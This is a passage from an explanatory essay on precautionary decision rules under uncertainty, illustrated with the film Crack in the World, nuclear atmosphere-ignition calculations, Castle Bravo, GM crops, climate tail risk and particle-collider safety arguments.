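- Test first: 80a − 10(1 − a) = 90a − 10
- Abandon: 0

The commissioners abandon the project if *a* is below 1/9, or about 0.11, which means giving the worst result more than eight times as much weight as the best. They fire only if *a* is above about 0.998, which means giving the best result at least about 500 times as much weight as the worst. Between those values, they test. Setting *a* to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives *maximax*, under which only the best results count and the commissioners fire.

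The fourth rule, *expected value*, needs a probability. If *q* is the chance that the crust is weak, the average result is 100 − 10,100*q* for firing, 80 − 90*q* for testing and 0 for abandoning. Firing has the highest average only if *q* is below about 0.2 percent, and abandoning only if *q* is above about 89 percent.

Because testing is best across such a wide range, the commissioners don't need an exact probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only that a probability lies within some range. If geologists could say only that the chance of a weak crust was between 1 and 50 percent, expected value would still favour testing. Sunstein makes a similar point about a technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake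 wherever in that range the benefits fall.

If geologists could not give even a range, the commissioners might apply the principle of insufficient reason and treat both states as equally likely. Testing would then have the best average, at 35. Sunstein considers the principle arbitrary, since having no reason to think one state more likely is not a reason to think them equally likely. The answer also depends on how the states are divided. If a geologist listed nine kinds of weakness and gave each the same probability as a sound crust, the chance of a weak crust would be 90 percent and the commissioners would abandon the project.

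### When the worst case should decide

Maximin looks foolish when it means giving up 80 to avoid losing 10, but it is more sensible in other cases. Sunstein describes an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended the rule in 2006. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, B is the obvious choice.

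Gardiner borrowed his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about what could be gained beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. When all these conditions hold, he recommends avoiding the worst case, a rule he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle.

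These conditions do not support abandoning Project Inner Space, because the worst result of testing is a loss of 10, which is easy to accept, and most people would care about gaining a practically unlimited source of energy. The conditions are more useful if the only choice is between firing and testing. Firing has an outcome that nobody could accept, and the most it can gain over testing is 20.

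Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein rejects the last claim, arguing that countries following maximin would have to spend a great deal at once and that higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty. Much of this disagreement is about the cost of the precaution, which economists can estimate without knowing the chance of catastrophe.

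Sunstein also says that Gardiner's argument risks being trivial, because anyone would remove a danger of catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. But people do get easy cases wrong. For example, Sorenson refused to wait a few months for a survey, and the commissioners allowed this.

A different objection, from economists, is that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. It would be absurdly cautious to turn down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster, but someone who has no idea of the chances isn't knowingly rejecting good odds.

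Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, identified four difficulties with using maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Precaution has to apply symmetrically, so the commissioners would have to look as carefully for the worst result of abandoning the project as for the worst result of firing. They would also have to say which result is worst, and a flooded coast is hard to compare with decades of poverty. Their choice would depend on which scenarios they counted as possible, and Hansson found it difficult to draw that line in a principled way. Finally, the choice depends on how people frame the problem, because local decisions that are each cautious can be incautious when combined. For example, if every farmer in a country plants the variety whose worst harvest is least bad, they may all plant the same one, and a single blight could then destroy the country's food.

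What maximin and minimax regret recommend depends heavily on which scenarios count as possible. If somebody had thought of the hydrogen in the film, the table would have had a third column, in which the survey finds a sound crust, the team fires, and disaster follows anyway. The worst result of testing first would then be slightly below −10,000, and both rules would favour abandoning the project. Nobody knew enough to add a column for hydrogen, but a nervous commissioner could have added one for dangers that nobody had thought of. A commissioner could do the same for almost any project, so maximin needs something like Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic. But that requirement excludes dangers that nobody can describe.

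*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution and instead describes several precautionary practices from navigation. Gardiner's conditions are more useful to the commissioners for recognising the clearest cases than for defining precaution.

### Giving the best case some weight

The legal scholar Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes the α-precautionary principle. Officials identify the best case plausible enough to consider and the worst case worth considering, then choose a weight α for the worst case. His α is the reverse of Hurwicz's *a*, so an α of 0.9 corresponds to an *a* of 0.1. Each case can be a whole scientific model with its own probabilities. Suppose one model predicts an average harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official with an α of 0.5 would treat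 the harm as $5.5 billion, leaving aside any extra allowance for risk.

Farber applied the rule to climate change with very optimistic assumptions. Warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion in the best case and a loss of $1,000 trillion, from the collapse of civilisation, in the worst. Even with an α of 0.01, doing nothing would cost 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion. He based the worst-case figure on an estimate of $10^16, which is $10,000 trillion, so his method should have given about $99 trillion.

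Farber recommends a milder policy for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Possible benefits include better cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some nanomaterials have damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. He would let research and development continue, fund safety studies, and restrict uses that might expose the public to these materials until more is known.

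The rule usefully makes officials state how pessimistic they are, but where they cut off the worst case can matter just as much. If Farber had chosen a worst case of $50 trillion for climate change, the same α of 0.01 would have made doing nothing look slightly beneficial.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is aversion to ambiguity, which is a dislike of unknown probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. Suppose geologists had established that exactly one crust in a thousand is weak, so that firing would average 89.9 and testing 79.9. Someone who disliked only ambiguity would no longer object to firing, but someone who avoids risk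 might still test first.

Sunstein worries that eliminating a technology's worst case may also eliminate the "miracles" it might produce. He thinks that eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Precautions can also create new dangers whose probabilities are just as uncertain. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. For instance, if a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, maximin would favour a ban, but most people would accept the possible loss.

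Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad hazards with known probabilities as high as 90 percent. Each would be expensive to remove. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for a disaster that is almost certain. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many.

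For Project Inner Space, the choice is fairly easy because testing keeps most of the benefit and removes the known danger. Without a test, the commissioners would face a much harder choice between firing and abandoning the project. Maximin and minimax regret would both favour abandoning it, but expected value would favour firing if the chance of a weak crust were below about 1 percent.

### The ruin argument

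The table describes a single decision, but people often take the same kind of risk many times. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that repetition makes even very small risks of ruin unacceptable.

Suppose each exposure has a chance *p* of causing ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If *p* is 0.001, the chance of ruin is 0.1 percent after one exposure, about 10 percent after 100 and about 63 percent after 1,000. If *p* is one in ten thousand, an example Taleb and colleagues use, it takes 10,000 exposures to reach 63 percent. In either case, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, so they conclude that people should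 treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't always hold. Firing one warhead is only one exposure, but a world that ran on magma would need many bore holes, so the commissioners should have considered the whole programme. They could also have limited the number of firings. If each firing carries a 0.1 percent risk, ten carry a total risk of about 1 percent. Repetition is therefore a reason to limit the total risk, and it justifies a complete ban only if no risk above zero is acceptable.

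The chance of catastrophe may also fall over time. If engineers halved the risk with each new borehole, starting from 0.1 percent, the total risk would stay below 0.2 percent no matter how many they drilled.

The third assumption is that the risk from each firing is independent of the others. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that deep explosions always crack the crust, and a 99.9 percent chance that they never do. The first firing would then reveal which is true, and the risk from a thousand firings would be 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent. The formula suits cases where every firing carries a fresh chance of catastrophe, and is less suitable when the uncertainty is about whether firings can cause one at all.

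Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which applies even if the risk is taken only once. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any chance above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

*Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a critical blog post, tests this with a hypothetical experiment that might give the world cheap fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. The author would run it. With about eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.008 of a life, and cheap clean power would probably save far more than that. Counting future generations would increase the expected loss, perhaps enormously, but it would have to be infinite to rule out the experiment regardless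 of the benefits. The author still accepts essentially zero tolerance for extinction risks outside such contrived cases.

### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply the ruin argument only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local and well studied. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and cannot then be recalled. In 2014, almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans grown in the United States were already genetically modified.

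Their paper also contrasts genetic engineering with traditional breeding. Farmers who breed plants make gradual changes, and a harmful variety usually dies out locally. Engineers can move a gene between distant species, and growers can then plant the result across the world within a few years. The paper says that growing a single crop over huge areas adds to the danger. It responds to the objection that banning these crops would cause hunger by saying that nobody should play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

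The biologist Trevor Charles asked how scientists could tell a global danger from a local one, and what mechanism might make the harm global. He also pointed out that farmers grow single crops over large areas without genetic engineering, and argued that genetic engineering should be compared with modern conventional breeding. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues compare ecosystems to banks, power grids and epidemics, in which failures spread through connections. They also cite a report on engineered plants that had spread uncontrollably.

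The same response discusses a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked breeding techniques by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Mutation breeding, which alters genes at random with chemicals or radiation and isn't usually considered genetic engineering, ranked as the most likely. Taleb and colleagues reply that the next three techniques do count as genetic engineering, and that the order might be different for effects on ecosystems. Even so, the ranking makes it harder to treat genetic engineering as uniquely dangerous.

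The agricultural economist Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, argues more generally that people should compare the risk of these crops with the risk of the alternatives. He also applies the repetition argument to benefits. If enough modified crops will eventually produce a disaster, they will also eventually produce an enormous benefit. This point is weaker because ruin, unlike a benefit, ends all later trials. His list of other risks that fit the argument, which includes conventional plant breeding, new diseases from animals, and artificial intelligence, is more damaging. If a worldwide spread of unknown effects is enough to justify a ban, it justifies banning much more than modified crops.

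Both sides use falls to explain their view. LSE's *Risky Business*, which defends the ruin argument, says that a person who keeps jumping off a two-storey building will eventually die. The critical blog post compares each new crop to a one-foot fall, and says that a hundred of these don't add up to one hundred-foot fall. It also says that even invasive species, which it considers far riskier, have devastated ecosystems without destroying them, because a new balance developed. Taleb and colleagues themselves say that shocks below some threshold don't accumulate. In their example, a coffee cup survives many small earthquakes but would break in one large one.

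The disagreement is therefore about what kind of risk each crop adds. The risk accumulates if each crop has a small chance of destroying everything, but not if each does a little damage from which nature recovers. Taleb and colleagues describe how modified genes could spread, but not how they would ruin the world's ecosystems or food supply. They think they don't have to, because evidence of ruin would come too late. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explained both how the organisms might spread and why they might kill, so they have a much stronger case for using the ruin argument.

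Beard and Polfer (2017) conclude that Taleb's approach goes too far because it ignores the benefits of modified crops and the ways to reduce their risks, and not far enough because it misses the real source of systemic danger. Their article, *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommends that regulators examine the role any new organism could play in wider systems and how people would grow it, whether or not it was engineered. This keeps the most useful part of the ruin argument, the distinction between local and global harm.

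### The dismal theorem

Expected value can also fail when the loss has no upper limit. If the −10,000 in the table were −1,000,000, firing would be best only if the chance of a weak crust were below about 0.002 percent. If the loss were infinite, firing would not be best at any chance above zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that a similar problem can arise even if no one puts an infinite loss in the table.

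His argument depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, extreme outcomes are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Human weight is an example, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, extremes are rare but can dominate the total, as they do with wealth.

A fat tail can make the average loss infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose a project has a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the average loss (1/2 × 2 = 1, 1/4 × 4 = 1), so the average is infinite. If the probabilities of the same losses were 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, they would shrink faster than the losses grow, and the average loss would be only 3.

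Weitzman argued that ignorance can produce a fat tail by itself. Disasters are rare, so past data contain few of them and give little evidence of how quickly the tail thins out. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, someone who has to estimate its spread must allow for the spread being larger than it looks, and doing so gives their estimated distribution a fat tail. In 2009, Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that climate change would cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance that it would cause more than 20°C.

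He called his result the *dismal theorem*. According to the climate economist Nordhaus (2010), it holds that under certain conditions society's expected loss from improbable catastrophes is indefinitely large, so standard cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied. The conditions concern both the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The probability distribution must have a fat tail, and the loss in welfare must be able to grow without limit. In many economic models it can, since welfare falls indefinitely as consumption approaches zero.

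If losses have an upper limit, the average loss is finite. In the example above, if no loss can exceed about a million (2^20), the average is 21. Farber quotes Nordhaus's estimate that all future world consumption is worth about $10^16 today. On that figure, a 1 percent chance of losing everything has an expected cost of $100 trillion, which is huge, but economists can compare it with the cost of prevention. Any finite value avoids the theorem's conclusion, including a higher one for people who object that humanity is worth more than its consumption.

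Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that Weitzman was right that the choice of distribution is important, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out many kinds of uncertainty. The economist Robert Pindyck used a thin-tailed distribution that still allowed for extreme warming. According to Farber, he found a case for only moderate emissions cuts. Pindyck also admitted that there were no data for judging the likelihood of warming above 5°C, and that a fat tail could justify spending far more.

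These replies refute the claim that the expected loss must be infinite, but they are less effective against Weitzman's broader point that the answer depends on a part of the distribution nobody can measure. If the limit in the example rises from about a million to about a trillion (2^40), the average loss rises from 21 to 41, and about half of it comes from outcomes with a combined chance of less than one in a million. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities.

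### When every option might end in catastrophe

In the original table, abandoning the project is perfectly safe. Manson's objection was that caution might end in disaster too, for example in a war over the last of the oil. Adding that war, and leaving out the test for simplicity, gives a new table:

| Option | No disaster | Firing would crack the crust | Going without the energy would cause a war |
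|---|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

Both options now have a worst result of −10,000, so maximin ranks them equally. Raising the estimated cost of the war by 1 would make firing the maximin choice, and then raising the cost of the crack by 2 would switch it back to abandoning. Nobody could estimate the cost of either disaster that precisely, so a rule that depends on such small differences gives no useful guidance.

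Infinite losses make this worse, because if both disasters are infinitely bad, firing and abandoning both have an infinite expected loss, even if the crack had a 90 percent chance of happening and the war had one chance in a trillion. Someone who treats all small chances of infinite loss as equally bad must therefore treat large chances as no worse. Hájek and Jackson discuss similar problems with infinite values and tiny probabilities in Pascal's wager.

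Taleb and colleagues' partial answer is to prefer removing something to adding something new. Nature has survived billions of years of small variations, so leaving a system alone usually has a much better record than changing it. This rule would favour abandoning the project if the alternative were an undisturbed planet. It helps less when the alternative is to keep burning the last of the oil, because industrial societies have no record of surviving that.

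Expected value can still rank the options if the losses are finite. With the numbers in the table, the commissioners should fire unless the crack is about one percentage point more likely than the war. They may not know either probability, but they can compare the evidence for each disaster. Rampion had a credible mechanism for the crack. If nobody can describe one for the war, the commissioners have good reason to think the crack is more likely.

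## How far to trust a calculation that rules catastrophe out

When a single trial could be fatal, watching for trouble doesn't help, because nobody may be left to act on what they see. In an extreme case that physicists have considered, a collision in a particle collider could start a bubble of altered space that expands at the speed of light and leaves nothing alive, and no warning could travel ahead of it. In such cases people have to decide beforehand, relying only on a safety claim, an argument that the chance of catastrophe is below some level. Sorenson made one when he told the commissioners that the heat of his warhead would melt the barrier without a dangerous shock.

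Safety claims about catastrophes often include very small probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why it is naive to take these numbers at face value. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk assuming its argument is sound. The figure cannot fully account for the chance that the argument is wrong, which may be much larger than one in a billion.

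### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is then the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument, which is the number in the report. The probability that people actually need is P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure for the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand.

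- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a calculation that gave a lower probability would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. If that replaced the one in a billion and the other two numbers stayed the same, the total would still be one in a million. It would still be one in a million even with a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, which sets P(X|A) to zero.

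When the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. With a moderate risk, a mistake could just as easily go in either direction. Correcting for possible mistakes matters only when the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, unlike the same chance of a house fire.

Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. If there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should be accepted, the estimate would be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

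### Estimating the two unknown numbers

The formula depends on P(not A), the chance that the argument fails, and P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if it does. To estimate the first, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the number. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the argument has about a three in a thousand chance.

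Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The calculation itself can also fail, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Error rates in other work give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. One analysis of a database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, and estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes.

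Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the world are probably more careful than this. Many of the errors are also harmless, such as a rounding slip that doesn't change the conclusion. Someone who counts every slip as a failure should therefore use a higher P(not A) and a lower P(X|not A). Combining a P(not A) that counts trivial errors with a P(X|not A) that assumes the whole argument fails would exaggerate the risk.

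P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is harder to estimate. It helps to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem to someone who had never seen the argument. If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for an ordinary bridge, the bridge will probably stand anyway, because most bridges do. A new kind of experiment has no such record, so people have to ask what else would need to be true for it to end in disaster.

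### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build a nuclear bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether that would release enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding this "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, and Bethe said the matter was completely clear before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945.

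The calculations lacked a measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. They knew more about how a fireball loses energy. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that confirmed Compton's estimates of the loss through radiation. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July their conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to play up the earlier uncertainty.

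The best-known written version of the argument came a year after Trinity, in a classified report, LA-602, that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

1. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast fragments, which heat the nuclei around them.
2. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so the energy escapes.
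3. The burning can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Where the three physicists were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, lacking measurements, they assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor and found it "disquieting" that it fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures.

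The margin of 1.6, though small, applied only above 100 billion degrees. In a public article on the same question, Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to only about a million degrees, because much of its energy heats its own casing and other inert parts. The physicists therefore had two arguments, and one could fail without the other. Bombs could not make the air nearly hot enough, and even if they could, the air would lose energy too quickly to keep burning.

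As a third argument, Bethe pointed out that all the elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, where they take millions of years to react even at the centre, at about 20 million degrees. He treated this only as supporting evidence because the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

LA-602 ends more cautiously than its main result might suggest. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and they wanted more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the missing reaction rates. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of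 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it actually contains.

An earlier reassurance had turned out much worse. Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article about whether uranium experiments might blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction in uranium under water and watched it die out, and most scientists thought the same would happen elsewhere. They were right about the conditions in that experiment, but engineers soon made reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and bombs by using materials that fast neutrons can split. LA-602 was a better kind of argument because it covered every temperature, including ones no bomb could reach. Bethe still wanted physicists to study the question again before anyone tested an improved bomb.

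### "Three in a million"

Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project's scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and Buck wrote that the calculated figure was slightly less.

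In Buck's article, then, three in a million is the highest probability Compton would accept, and the calculated probability is some unstated number below it. In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure in a warning about nuclear explosions. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was simply impossible, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

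The three-in-a-million figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk. Buck published it fourteen years after the test, and LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss without giving any probability. Bethe also recalled that Compton had never seen his calculations. At most, the figure is a clue to how much risk Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending humanity, which seems inconsistent with tolerating any risk at all.

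Bethe's "simply impossible" refers to P(X|A). The formula still leaves some risk that he and his colleagues were wrong, but several separate arguments would have had to fail by huge margins. Those arguments and their margins are a much better reason for confidence than any figure in Buck's article.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues say its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a contemporary account that the Future of Life Institute later put online, gives the expected range as 4 to 6 megatons and the result as about 14. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

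The bomb contained two kinds of lithium. Its designers expected neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that would then fuse, and they treated lithium-7 as inert. But the neutrons in the explosion were fast enough to make tritium from lithium-7 too. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general physics but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

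The designers of Castle Bravo had put the lithium-7 in the bomb themselves, so a reviewer could have gone through the list of ingredients and asked what would happen if each supposedly inert one reacted. In *Crack in the World*, nobody knew about the underground hydrogen, and no check of Sorenson's calculations would have revealed it.

Castle Bravo also gives a rough idea of how large a safety margin should be. Its designers underestimated the explosion by a factor of between two and four, and an error of that size would exceed a margin of 1.6. It would not have mattered for atmospheric ignition at the temperatures bombs actually produce, where the margin was many powers of ten.

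### Particle colliders

Physicists faced the problem again with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, and then with the LHC near Geneva. Both machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Besides the expanding bubble, known as vacuum decay, critics worried about black holes and *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, and a collider made a negatively charged clump of it, the clump might attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

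The main reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see evidence of it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this argument about vacuum decay in 1983, and others extended it to the remaining two dangers.

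The comparison is weaker for strangelets, because one created by a cosmic ray hitting the stationary Moon would fly on at great speed and may pass through without reacting. A head-on collision between two beams in a collider can leave a slow strangelet, which has more time to do damage. In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars, which they would destroy. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for such strangelets to be common. The three physicists concluded that the chance of RHIC producing a dangerous one was below two in a billion per year.

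Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. The physicist Adrian Kent found that different versions of the paper that made the argument misstated the risk figures, though these may have been only typing errors.

For black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Mangano published a review in 2008 that uses several lines of defence:

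- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies and done visible damage.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

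The last two arguments matter only if the ones before them fail, so the combination is much stronger than any one of them. If three independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments by the same people, using some of the same physics, are unlikely to be fully independent. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared assumption is wrong and all three fail as a result, the chance of all three failing is at least one in 10,000.

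Ord and colleagues praise this approach but think the review should not settle the question. As an example, they use a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million to stay within that limit. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in the case where it is wrong must be below 0.15 percent, and they see no good reason to be so confident.

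Even if the safety argument is flawed, though, a disaster might still be unlikely. The collider would have to produce black holes, and they would have to lose their charge, grow quickly and not evaporate. If each of these four steps still had a one in ten chance after somebody found a flaw in the argument, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000, comfortably below the limit. The one in ten figure is invented, and a single error in physics could make several steps more likely at once. But estimates like this could show whether the remaining risk is worth worrying about, which the formula alone cannot do.

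The paper's practical advice is easier to accept. Other people should repeat the calculations independently, and a "red" team should try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue" team attempts an objective assessment. The commissioners in the film relied on Sorenson alone for both roles.

### What survival proves

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a different problem with the cosmic-ray argument. Suppose that collisions in nature destroy 99 out of every 100 planets like the Earth. Everyone alive would still be on a surviving planet and would see a history without such a disaster, just as they would in a perfectly safe universe. The Earth's survival therefore seems to be poor evidence that collisions are safe. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had by then been running for five years on a safety argument with this gap.

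Sandberg suggests pointing to the Moon or more distant objects, because people could have survived to see one ruined. That works for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, because the bubble would have killed anyone who might have noticed it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If such catastrophes were common, few planets would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Their result depends on a model of when planets formed, so it has some chance of being wrong too.

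An *anthropic shadow* is a gap of this kind in the record of past disasters, which exists because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. People disagree about how much it should affect estimates of risk. Suppose a man swallows a pill that is either harmless or kills 99 people in 100. If he wakes up the next morning, he should be much more confident that the pill was harmless, even though he could never have observed his own death. By the same reasoning, the Earth's survival is strong evidence of safety, because it was 100 times more likely in a safe universe than in the dangerous one.

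The man existed before he took the pill, however, while humans appeared only after the Earth had been through billions of years of collisions. If the universe has enough planets, somebody will be alive to ask whether collisions are safe, even if they are not. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as the evidence. The survival of this particular planet would favour safety, but the mere existence of observers somewhere would favour neither side. Collider physicists can mostly avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival, such as the Moon and old stars.

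### How small a risk is small enough?

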